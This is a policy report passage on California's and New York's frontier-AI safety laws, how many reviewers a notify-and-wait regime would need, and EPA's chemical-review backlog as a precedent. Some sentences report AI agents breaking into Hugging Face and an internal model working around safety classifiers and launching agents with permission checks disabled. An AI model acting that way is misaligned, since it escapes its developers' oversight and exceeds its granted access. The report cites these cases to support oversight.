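The California and New York laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The main duties apply to large developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, from $10 million and $30 million in the text that the legislature passed in 2025. It also dropped a prohibition on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Older summaries describe the stricter 2025 text. Mondaq's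 *New York's RAISE Act*, for example, gives the higher fines.

| | California (SB 53, as passed in 2025) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended in 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Brings cases | Attorney General | Attorney General; the office itself for registration faults |
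| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Charge on developers | None | A share of the office's costs |
| First annual summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Power to delay a release | None | None |

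New York's registration rule comes closest to a condition on release. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not deploy a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and need not describe any particular model. It lasts for two years, and the developer does not have to wait after filing it before deploying a model.

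The transparency report describes the model and summarizes the developer's risk assessments and their results. The developer must publish it before or at release, so state officials may first see it on the day of release. A notify-and-wait rule would require much the same document several weeks earlier.

### California's Office of Emergency Services

In California the reports go to the agency that handles earthquakes and other disasters. The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the whole agency, according to a California Senate budget paper. About $2.2 billion of that is federal money, and the agency administers a large portfolio of grants. These totals don't show how many people handle AI reports, and none of the agency's nine divisions is devoted to AI.

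The agency's relevant skills are in cybersecurity. It oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose staff should be able to judge how serious a reported cyberattack is and whom to warn. But the agency would need new specialists to determine whether an unreleased model could carry out such an attack, and to assess the risks of biological weapons and loss of control.

SB 53 did not cover the most serious AI incident of its first year, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. New York's law might not cover a similar break-in either, because of how it defines a critical safety incident. Most categories in the definition require a death or injury, or harm on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion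 in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

A review before release might not have caught this incident either, because most of the agents were running on an unreleased internal OpenAI research model (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). However, both states ask large developers for a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could alert an agency to a dangerous model long before the developer filed a notice, if someone at the agency could distinguish worrying summaries from routine ones.

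California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). A subpoena goes further than the reporting system and can force a company to hand over documents, but this kind of investigation starts after something has gone wrong and has no deadline. OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

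Outsiders have also checked whether developers comply. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 with its latest models because it had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the accusation on 14 September, eleven days after GPT-6 Astra's release. Right or wrong, the accusation is encouraging for the simplest kind of paper review, because a small group with no access to the model compared what a company had promised with what it had published in well under 30 days. A state agency could do the same with a few careful readers.

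The public will get its first official summary of California's incident reports after 1 January 2027, when the agency's annual reports begin. The law requires the agency to combine the incidents and remove the companies' names, so legislators will learn something about how many incidents there were but will find it hard to tell whether the agency handled any one of them well.

### New York's new office

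New York's office is called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, just over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Marc Gilman, the new deputy director, is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at an AI security company and teaches compliance at Fordham University's law school. His background is well suited to setting up a reporting system, but an office that had to decide whether a model was safe to release would also need a senior scientist.

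DIGIT will have work besides frontier models. When Hochul proposed it in January, she planned for it to enforce a set of state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). For the RAISE Act alone, it has to register developers, run the channel for incident reports, read the quarterly summaries, and write an annual report that may recommend changes to the law.

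Attorney General Letitia James is building a separate team to bring cases. She announced it on 17 November and chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The team was still hiring. It will also enforce other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in the office and develop policy proposals. Its lawyers could defend an objection in court but would need DIGIT or someone else to supply technical evidence.

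DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. The act requires the office to publish a list of those that register. The list will show anyone planning a notify-and-wait rule how many companies might file notices, though not how often each would file.

Under the rule in force from January, which Public.Law publishes as *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the department divides the office's operating expenses among large developers in "pro rata shares". The rule does not set an amount or define what the shares are proportional to. A company that fails to register or corrects false information late can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, and one that fails to pay may also have to pay what it owes.

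### Receiving a report and judging a model

A small office can manage the work that the RAISE Act creates. If ten large developers registered and each sent four summaries a year, and each summary took three person-days to review, the summaries would take 120 person-days, or about half of one person's working year. Incident reports would add an unpredictable amount of work. The act requires the office to review every report from a developer but doesn't set a deadline for completing the review.

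Testing a single model could take 200 person-days, as estimated for the AI Office, which is more time than it takes to read a year's worth of summaries. The work also has to happen when the developer files. An official dealing with an emergency can put a quarterly summary aside for two weeks, but the same delay would use up nearly half of a 30-day window.

A mistake in approving a model would also have worse consequences than a mistake in reading a summary. If DIGIT misreads a summary, it can write to the developer. If it wrongly clears a dangerous model, millions of people may be using it before anyone notices, and if it wrongly blocks a safe one, it is likely to be sued. An agency making that decision needs written standards for what counts as too dangerous, and neither state's law contains any. Both laws instead require developers to set their own thresholds and hold them to those thresholds.

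To review notices, either state would have to add testers in several fields, secure access to models, computing power and a legal power to object. Access may be the most urgent. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT consider asking for more reports and publications, but it doesn't mention running a model, so a developer could refuse to provide a version without safeguards. The state would also need somewhere safe to test such a version. The act already requires DIGIT to limit who can see confidential reports, but making sure that a model under test cannot reach the internet is much harder than restricting access to documents.

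The legislature would have to grant the power to object. That could happen in New York, where Hochul planned to propose further AI safety laws within weeks of the portal's opening, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026).

### New York's research center

New York may be able to draw testers from outside the civil service. On 10 November Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, based at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists who will evaluate the most advanced models. According to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), the state has asked the center to work with DIGIT. The center plans to study biosecurity, the behavior of autonomous systems, and methods for understanding how models work, among other fields, so it could help where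 government testers are generally weakest.

Eighty scientists is more than double the estimated staff of CAISI, but the comparison overstates New York's capacity for reviews. The scientists will stay at their home institutions around the state, where most presumably teach and do their own research. If each spent a tenth of their time on reviews, the center would supply the equivalent of eight full-time people. Academics also choose their own questions and publish on their own schedule, whereas a regulator with a deadline needs people who will drop other work on the day a notice arrives. The state could pay for a permanent group inside the center to handle notices this way.

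The center has $55 million to start with. Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, gave $30 million, and the state invested $25 million, according to the state university system (SUNY, 2026). Spent evenly over five years, the total would come to $11 million a year, slightly more than Congress gave CAISI for 2026. The money has to cover scientific research and training as well as tests.

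Computing power looks like the smallest of New York's problems. The center will use Empire AI, a $500 million public-private project that provides computing for research, while CAISI probably has about $1 million a year to spend on computing. The center's testers would have to share Empire AI's machines with other researchers, and the machines would help most with open-weight models, which testers can run themselves. Developers normally keep closed models on their own servers, so to test those the state would need the developer's cooperation more than computing power.

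### The case for the Department of Financial Services

The best argument for having the Department of Financial Services do the reviews is that it already supervises complicated companies that know more about their own risks than any official does. It examines banks and insurers, handles their confidential records and charges them for the cost. It also enforces its own cybersecurity regulation, according to Mondaq. Staff with that experience know how to question a company's account of its own controls, which is a large part of a paper review. They know much less about elicitation and can't learn it in the weeks after a notice arrives.

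Charging developers would solve much of the funding problem. At IFP's estimate of $454,000 a year for each CAISI employee, 20 testers would cost about $9 million. Split equally among ten developers, each would pay about $900,000, which is less than 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that the RAISE Act treats as large. The US Food and Drug Administration charges device makers in a similar way. But the RAISE Act allows the department to recover only the cost of administering the act's duties, which do not include testing. The legislature would have to add testing to those duties before the department could bill developers for it.

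The department's connections with other states could also reduce how much it has to read. Narayan proposes that states share confidential AI safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York and California could then compare what they have learned about the same developer without a new law, but neither could use the platform to test the developer's model.

### Salaries and the supply of evaluators

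Even if a state can charge its costs to developers, its ordinary pay scales may keep it from matching AI companies' salaries. New York could exempt a few dozen posts from those scales, as Britain did for UK AISI. A state could also hire from the many foreign researchers who work in American AI, while CAISI can employ only US citizens. The Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on noncitizens in its competitive civil service in *Sugarman v. Dougall* (1973). California has the further advantage that many of these researchers already live there.

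Contracting out would let the states avoid their pay scales, but evaluators would still be scarce. If regulators in Brussels, Washington, Albany and Sacramento each wanted ten outside evaluators for the same model in the same month, they would need 40 people from a small pool. Many of these evaluators also work for the developers, so some would have a conflict of interest. The states would do better to hire one team jointly, or to pay for extra tests in a review that another government was already running. CAISI might share its results, but state officials without security clearances could not see the classified part of its work.

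Federal opposition could make recruitment even harder. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. A law that let a state delay a major release would be an obvious target. Because a court could strike down the law, specialists with secure jobs might hesitate to join a testing team, and a state might hesitate to sign a long contract with an outside evaluator.

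## How many reviewers a 30-, 60- or 90-day window needs

A regulator that received 60 notices a year and tested every model for 20 working days would need about 64 testers, and a 90-day window would not lower that number. No reviewing body in Brussels, Washington, Albany or Sacramento has that many. About 16 people could review the same notices if they only read the developers' files. The number of notices is the least certain of these figures. Developers might file 15 a year or more than 78, depending on how the law defines a frontier model.

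### Releases in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI alone would have given a regulator 18 model launches to review between February and mid-November. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list eleven launches between 5 February and 7 October. *Our latest work* (2026), a page from the AI research group Epoch AI, adds a twelfth, Fable 5.2, which the group had tested by 17 November. OpenAI released six main models over the same months: GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

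If every version needed its own notice, the two companies would have filed at least 30. Anthropic would have filed three more, for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI would have filed at least nine more, for the Pro versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4, and GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-Rosalind-6. Requiring notices for updates too would add more. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists eight recent safety documents. None is for a new flagship, and two cover October updates to Sol and Luna.

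Some of these extra notices would need less than a full review. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, so testers could measure its abilities once and repeat only the tests of the safeguards. It is harder to tell in advance how much review an update needs, because a regulator has to look at the update to learn whether it changed anything that matters.

For the rest of the industry, the best public record is the table behind Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. It lists at least 30 models released between 27 January and 16 June 2026, 17 from American developers and 13 from Chinese ones. At that rate, developers would release about 78 models in a full year, 44 of them American. The table counts small and Pro versions separately, so it is closer to a count of releases than of new flagships.

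### How the threshold changes the count

Most proposals would cover only models above a threshold, usually of training compute. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York use 10²⁶. Strong models can fall below these thresholds if they took relatively little compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3 percent below the EU's threshold, and that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴.

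Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how many models will pass such thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total computing power available for AI, assumed that 40 percent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projected the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models. Both give running totals for the fixed thresholds, so the number of new models in a year is that year's total minus the previous year's.

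| Threshold | New models in 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | 32 | 40 | 48 | Kumar and Manning |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | 17 | 23 | 34 | Kumar and Manning |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | 20 | 50 | Not given | Epoch AI |
| At least a tenth of the largest training run to date | 15 | 16 | 15 | Kumar and Manning |

The two forecasts of new models above 10²⁶ FLOP nearly agree for 2026, but Epoch AI's is more than twice as high for 2027. Under either forecast, a fixed threshold would cover more new models each year, so a regulator with enough staff in its first year would soon fall behind. A threshold that moved with the largest training run would keep the number roughly steady.

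Neither forecast is precise. Kumar and Manning's 90 percent range for the moving threshold in 2026 runs from 6 models to 29. When they applied their method to the years 2020 to 2023, every real count fell within the predicted range, but some were close to its edge. Outsiders struggle to count even past models. Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10²⁵ operations by about mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. Developers know how much computing they used, so the regulator would learn the true number from their notices, but it would have to hire its staff before the notices arrived.

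Both forecasts also count fewer models than a rule covering every release would. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. A law that required a notice for each large training run might therefore produce 17 to 20 notices a year at the 10²⁶ threshold, while one that required a notice for each release could produce about that many from Anthropic and OpenAI alone. Kumar and Manning point out that a rule might also apply to companies that modify someone else's model, which their forecast leaves out.

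A rule that covered only models more capable than the developer's previous best would have excluded at least five of Anthropic's twelve launches. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 ranks that model below the company's most capable one, and Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Sonnet 5 a month later. Its descriptions of Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also place them below its best model.

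A fixed danger threshold would exclude far fewer models. Anthropic (2026) treats even Haiku 5.5, its small and cheap model, as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. As small models improve, more of them will pass any fixed danger threshold, just as more models pass a fixed compute threshold.

### Internal, foreign and open-weight models

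Requiring notices for internal use could add some for models that never go on sale. One reason to cover internal use is that Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers, and very rare ones in which it started other agents with permission checks turned off. Such cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. If each of the five companies that have testing agreements with CAISI used two unreleased models a year, internal use would add ten notices a year. A single notice could instead cover both internal use and later release, which would make the notice arrive earlier without raising the total.

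Internal models have no release date to tie a notice to, and they change continually during training, so it is hard to choose when to file. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August under new security requirements. Under a loosely written rule, the start of that run, its restart and the first internal use of the model could each have required a notice.

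Thirteen of the 30 models in Epoch AI's table are Chinese, so foreign models could make up a large part of the workload. Kumar and Manning assume that neither European nor American rules would apply to a model offered only in another country. But at least seven of the 30, six of them Chinese, came with downloadable weights, which people anywhere can use whether or not the developer files a notice. A regulator would probably want to test the strongest of these even without a notice. IFP argues that the US government should regularly assess both open and closed models, domestic and foreign. Exempting foreign developers would therefore reduce the number of notices more than the amount of work.

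### The formulas and an example

A regulator needs two figures to plan its staff. The first is the number of reviews open at any one time:

Open cases = notices per year × window in days ÷ 365

This is an instance of Little's law, a standard result about queues, and it gives an average for a regulator that uses the whole window on every notice. The second is the number of testers:

Testers = (notices per year × person-days per review) ÷ (working days per person × share of time spent on reviews)

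The window does not appear in the second formula, which is why a longer one leaves the average workload unchanged.

As an illustration, suppose developers file 60 notices a year, which is more than the forecast number of large training runs but fewer than the 78 releases a year in Epoch AI's table. Suppose also that eight people spend 20 working days on each model, reading the developer's file and running tests, and that each person works 200 days a year after leave, public holidays and training. Each review then takes 160 person-days.

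The regulator then has 9,600 person-days of work a year, which 48 testers could do if they did nothing else and no review overran. Testers also have to build new tests, advise lawyers on objections and help hire colleagues. If reviews take 75 percent of their time, the regulator needs 64 testers. On average, about five cases are open at once under a 30-day window, 10 under a 60-day window and 15 under a 90-day window.

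The example is not extreme, because it assumes eight people per model and earlier estimates for the AI Office and New York assumed ten. Using ten would raise the number of testers from 64 to 80.

Sixty-four testers also need managers and support staff. IFP assumes one support post for every six to ten technical ones, based on UK AISI and METR, so the team would have 71 to 75 people. At the cost per CAISI employee derived from IFP's figures, the team would cost $32 million to $34 million a year, more than the administration has requested for all of CAISI in 2027.

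### What a longer window buys

A longer window helps when several notices arrive together, because testers can review the models one after another. Developers do release models in bunches. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek each released a model in the nine days from 16 to 24 April. *July 2026 AI Releases* (Sankrityayan, 2026) lists flagship or near-flagship models from four major developers, the first models from two newcomers, and the largest open-weight model published up to then, all within 31 days.

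If six notices arrive on the same day, a regulator with a 30-day window has to test all six models at once, which takes 48 people. With 60 days it can test three models and then the other three, so 24 people are enough. With 90 days it can test two models at a time, which takes 16 people.

Those numbers leave only one working day for the decision in a 30-day window and four in a 90-day window. Reserving ten calendar days for the decision changes the 30-day result most, because it takes away a third of the testing time.

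| Window | Average open cases | Testers for six notices at once | The same, with ten days kept for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5 | 48 | 69 |
| 60 days | 10 | 24 | 27 |
| 90 days | 15 | 16 | 17 |

The last column assumes that extra people can shorten the testing, which is only partly true. Twelve people can split the biology, cyber and safeguards tests into smaller shares than eight can, but they can't speed up a test that takes a week to run.

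The 16 or 17 people in the 90-day row could handle only six notices arriving together. They could not keep up with 60 notices a year, an average of about 15 every 90 days. The table shows how far a longer window spreads out a peak, but the regulator still needs 48 to 64 testers for the year's work.

Even 48 full-time testers would sometimes be too few, because notices would arrive unevenly. If all the testers are free at the start of a period and nobody is on leave, they can handle six models in 30 days. If notices arrive independently of one another, the Poisson distribution (the standard formula for random arrivals) gives a 23 percent chance of seven or more in that time. In 90 days the testers can handle 18 models, and the chance of 19 or more notices is about 17 percent. Real notices would probably bunch more than this, since developers react to each other's releases. The gain from a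 90-day window is worthwhile, but a regulator staffed for the average would still fall behind fairly often.

Longer windows also overlap more. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 60 days later. To keep those dates under a 90-day rule, it would have had to file for Opus 5 on 25 April and for Opus 5.5 on 24 June. The regulator would have been reviewing both for a month, before it had reached a conclusion on Opus 5. Anthropic might instead have skipped a version or released later, and if the rule led developers to release fewer, larger updates, there would be fewer notices. Neither forecast accounts for this effect, which nobody can measure until such a rule exists.

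### Reading every file and testing a few models

Paper reviews take much less work. Reading one safety report takes only a few days, but reviewers also have to compare it with the developer's earlier reports, send questions and judge the answers. If that takes four people ten working days, or 40 person-days, 60 notices need 12 reviewers who spend all their time on reviews, or 16 who spend 75 percent of their time on them.

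A regulator could also test one model in five and review the other four on paper. The 12 hands-on reviews at 160 person-days each and 48 paper reviews at 40 each would take 3,840 person-days a year, half of them for the 12 tested models. The regulator would need 20 people with no slack, or 26 at 75 percent utilization.

Anthropic already varies its own testing in a similar way. It assessed Haiku 5.5's chemical and biological abilities with automated tests alone, without the human experts and participants it uses for its most capable models, because Haiku 5.5 is not at the frontier. A developer knows its model well when it makes that choice, but a regulator would have to make it within the first few days of a window, relying largely on what the developer says.

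| Type of review for 60 notices | Person-days a year | Staff if reviews take all their time | 75 percent | 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on testing of every model | 9,600 | 48 | 64 | 96 |
| Hands-on testing of one in five | 3,840 | 20 | 26 | 39 |
| Paper review only | 2,400 | 12 | 16 | 24 |

The mix also works better when several notices arrive at once. If six arrive together under a 30-day window, with ten days kept for the decision, the work takes about 26 people if one model needs testing and about 35 if two do. A quota of one in five gives no protection in months when most of the new models look dangerous, which is when the regulator matters most.

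### The staff that exist

The next table compares the 75 percent figures with the number of people each body could probably assign to reviews. These staffing estimates are based on the earlier accounts of each body's staff. The New York estimate assumes that the 80 scientists at the new research center would give a tenth of their time.

| Body | Possible reviewers | Every model tested (64 needed) | One in five tested (26 needed) | Paper review only (16 needed) |
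|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 20 to 38 | 26 to 44 short | Between 6 short and 12 to spare | 4 to 22 to spare |
| CAISI | About 20 | 44 short | 6 short | 4 to spare |
| New York | About 8 | 56 short | 18 short | 8 short |
| California | None known | 64 short | 26 short | 16 short |

The table makes the AI Office and CAISI look better staffed for reviews than they are, because their staff already have full-time jobs. If they could spend only half their time on reviews, the AI Office would need 39 people to test one model in five, one more than its whole safety unit employs. CAISI would need 24 people for paper reviews alone, probably a few more than it has.

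A team can also have enough reviewers overall but too few in one specialty. For example, a team of 26 with only two biologists could not test two models for biological risk at the same time, however many cyber specialists it had.

Governments could share the work, since most notices would concern the same models. If the AI Office and CAISI each tested half of the 12 models chosen for hands-on work and relied on the other's results for the rest, each would save at most 960 person-days a year, or six to seven testers at 75 percent. That would just about close CAISI's gap in the table. But each would have to trust the other's tests and receive the results before its own window closed.

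### The assumption that matters most

When only one assumption in the example changes at a time, the number of notices has the largest effect on how many reviewers the regulator needs. It needs 64 reviewers if developers file 60 notices a year, 16 if they file 15, and 84 if they file 78. The depth of review matters nearly as much. The regulator needs 16 reviewers if each notice takes 40 person-days and 80 if each takes 200. It needs between 48 and 96 depending on the share of their time reviewers spend on reviews. Changing the window from 30 days to 90 does not change the number needed.

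The number of notices is also the assumption a regulator has the least control over. When reviewers are overloaded, managers can shorten reviews or take people off other work, but only the law determines whether an update, a small version or an internal model needs a notice. CAISI's 20 or so reviewers could test every model if they received 15 notices a year, well spread out, and did little else. If there were 78 notices a year, the AI Office's entire safety unit could test fewer than half of the models, even if all 38 people were qualified testers.

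## Missed deadlines in chemical and medical device review

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) receives about 200 notices of new chemicals a year and has 90 days to decide on each one. It has usually taken more than six months, and in August 2025 more than two years' worth of notices were waiting. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives thousands of notices a year for medical devices and has generally met a 90-day target, partly because it stops counting days while it waits for companies to answer its questions. Under both systems a company cannot sell the product until the agency decides, so a shortage of reviewers leads to delay. EPA's record is more worrying for AI because its trouble began when Congress required it to decide on all notices without funding enough staff to review them.

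### The 90-day notice for new chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company that wants to make or import a new chemical must first send EPA a premanufacture notice. Until 2016 the company could go ahead after 90 days unless EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. EPA made a formal finding on about 20 percent of the notices and dropped the rest from review. An amendment that took effect on 22 June 2016 kept the 90-day review period but required EPA to make a finding on every notice. The company must now wait for that finding even if the 90 days run out.

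EPA can extend a review by up to 90 days for a good reason, but it has to publish the reason, and the company can challenge the extension in court. By early 2023 EPA had done this only once, because of a government shutdown, according to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Usually, though, EPA gets more time through a voluntary suspension, in which the company agrees to pause the review period. The company has little reason to refuse, since it cannot sell the chemical until EPA decides, and a hurried reviewer may well impose stricter conditions.

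EPA does not consider that it has missed its deadlines, because companies almost always agree to suspensions. It searched six years of records for late decisions without a suspension and found 22, most late by a week or less. GAO instead counts every calendar day from the notice to the decision, which is the fairer measure of how long companies wait. EPA (2019) used a similar measure for its own performance figures, counting a review as timely only if it ended within 90 days of a complete notice, with no allowance for extensions or suspensions.

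### How late the reviews are

The table combines GAO's timeliness figures with the yearly totals in EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. The number waiting is all notices received since the 2016 amendment minus those completed or withdrawn. It comes to 427 for 1 August 2025, which matches EPA's own count.

| Year | Notices received | Reviews completed | Waiting at year's end | Premanufacture notices decided within 90 days |
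|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 423 | 7% |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 574 | 3% |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 374 | 14% |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 249 | 8% |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 302 | 6% |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 384 | 0% (to 16 May) |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 439 | Not given |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 415 | Not given |
| 2025 (to 1 August) | 138 | 126 | 427 | Not given |

The last column uses calendar years and the others use fiscal years, which end in September. The first three columns of figures also include notices for new microbes and for new uses of known chemicals.

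EPA cut the backlog by more than half in 2019 and 2020. In those two years it let 444 chemicals onto the market without restrictions, 62 percent of the cases it completed, compared with 16 percent in 2017. The statistics don't show whether the chemicals were safer or the reviews were easier to pass, but there were doubts inside the program about how EPA reached its decisions. After several complaints to its hotline, EPA's Office of Inspector General audited the program and stated its main finding in the title of its report, *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023). A regulator under pressure can always clear a backlog by asking less of each applicant, and a count of completed reviews would make this look like progress.

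EPA did much better with notices for microbes, which fall under the same law and the same 90-day deadline. It decided 65 to 97 percent of them on time each year from 2017 to 2022. It completed only 13 to 40 of these reviews a year and used a separate process. GAO does not explain the difference, but the record suggests that a small group of specialists with its own queue can keep to a 90-day window.

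On 28 May 2026, EPA still had 453 new chemicals under review, of which 416 had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year, according to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026). The council represents chemical companies and wants faster reviews, and the same page gives slightly lower totals elsewhere, but its figures fit the trend in EPA's own data. In June, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that EPA had slightly reduced the backlog.

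In August 2025, 133 of the 427 pending notices were waiting on the companies, either for more information or for a signature on the order setting the company's conditions. The other 294 were waiting on EPA, about as many as it receives in a year and a half.

EPA does not expect to meet the 90-day limit soon. Its review of a chemical has 13 steps, and the seventh is a meeting where specialists compare their findings on the hazards. Notices filed in fiscal 2024 took an average of 196 days to reach that meeting, according to EPA's *FY 2027 Performance Goals* (2026). The target for 2027 is 156 days, so even if EPA meets it, the average chemical will be only about halfway through the process more than two months after the deadline.

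Nearly all of these reviews end with permission to sell. Of about 1,200 premanufacture notices that EPA decided between June 2016 and May 2022, it banned none and held back 13 until the company did more tests. It allowed 655 with restrictions, such as limits on how much a company may make, so the reviews did change how companies use many chemicals. Companies also withdrew 380 notices of all types, some perhaps because they expected a refusal. But for most applicants the main burden was the wait. Of the 19 manufacturers interviewed for GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), 16 had experienced delays, and 11 said the process had harmed relations with their customers. Six said it favored chemicals already on the market. Some new chemicals are meant to replace more dangerous ones, so a slow review can also keep the more dangerous ones in use longer.

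### New duties without enough staff

The amendment took effect the day President Obama signed it, when EPA already had several hundred chemicals under review, according to EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016). The agency had no time to hire people or write guidance before the new duty applied. Officials told GAO that it was like "building an airplane as they fly it".

EPA says the change increased its workload about fivefold, because it had made findings on only 20 percent of notices and now had to make them on all. That would be true if the number of notices had stayed the same, but companies began to file far fewer. They filed 589 premanufacture notices in fiscal 2015, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*, and 167 in fiscal 2024. One-fifth of 589 is about 118, so by 2024 EPA had to make only about 40 percent more findings a year than before the change. The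 early years were much harder, because EPA received 416 premanufacture notices in fiscal 2017 on top of the cases it had inherited. It has never fully recovered from that start, even though the number of notices has since fallen by more than half.

Staff numbers hardly changed in those years. The office that reviews both new and existing chemicals had about 300 full-time posts in July 2018 and 305 in fiscal 2022, when EPA estimated that it needed 374. Between September 2021 and September 2022 it hired 26 people and lost 23. The shortage was worst among the specialists who assess risks to human health. Every ordinary chemical needs a health assessment, but in June 2022 the new chemicals division had two of these specialists. EPA had made the shortage worse in 2020 with a reorganization that moved about 15 percent of the people reviewing new chemicals to other work.

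EPA's spending on reviewing new and existing chemicals was flat from fiscal 2016 to 2022, averaging $59.7 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026). It rose to $82.8 million in 2023 and 2024 and $96.4 million in 2025. Completed reviews did not increase in 2023 but rose by almost half in 2024, which looks like the delay one would expect while an agency hires and trains people. The backlog was still 427 in August 2025, higher than before the spending increase. The Congressional Research Service warns that more funding may not speed up the most complex reviews, and some of the money went to chemicals already on the market, which have their own deadlines.

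Hiring has also slowed. EPA reports that it took an average of 84 days to fill a post in fiscal 2020 and 138 days in 2025. Once hired, new reviewers may have to work beside senior staff for a long time before they can assess a chemical alone, which leaves senior staff less time for their own reviews. An agency that discovers a shortage of reviewers when the notices arrive cannot fix it within a 90-day window.

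GAO and EPA disagree about how much poor management contributed to the missed deadlines. GAO found that EPA had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping reviewers and had not yet used its authority from Congress to hire up to 25 scientists outside the normal civil service rules. EPA replied that the lack of money mattered more. The inspector general largely sided with EPA, reporting in August 2023 that reviews ran late because EPA lacked staff, according to the National Law Review. Both explanations are probably right, but better planning alone could not have provided the missing 69 posts.

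EPA was missing its deadlines before the Biden administration. In 2018, under the first Trump administration, it decided only 3 percent of premanufacture notices on time. The backlog did grow under Biden, and Douglas Troutman, who runs EPA's chemicals office, told an industry conference in February 2026 that this was because the Biden administration had other priorities (Kelleher 2026, *EPA official touts controversial TSCA reforms*).

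The 2016 amendment lets EPA recover up to a quarter of its costs through fees from companies. In 2018 the agency expected to collect $20 million a year, but in most years from 2019 to 2024 it collected between $2.7 million and $5.5 million. It raised the fee for a new-chemical notice from $16,000 to $37,000 in 2024, although it acknowledges that higher fees tend to go with fewer notices. Its authority to charge fees was due to end in September 2026. Congress put off a longer renewal and extended it only to 11 December, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Funding that may stop in three months makes it hard for an agency to offer scientists long-term jobs.

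### Incomplete notices and old computers

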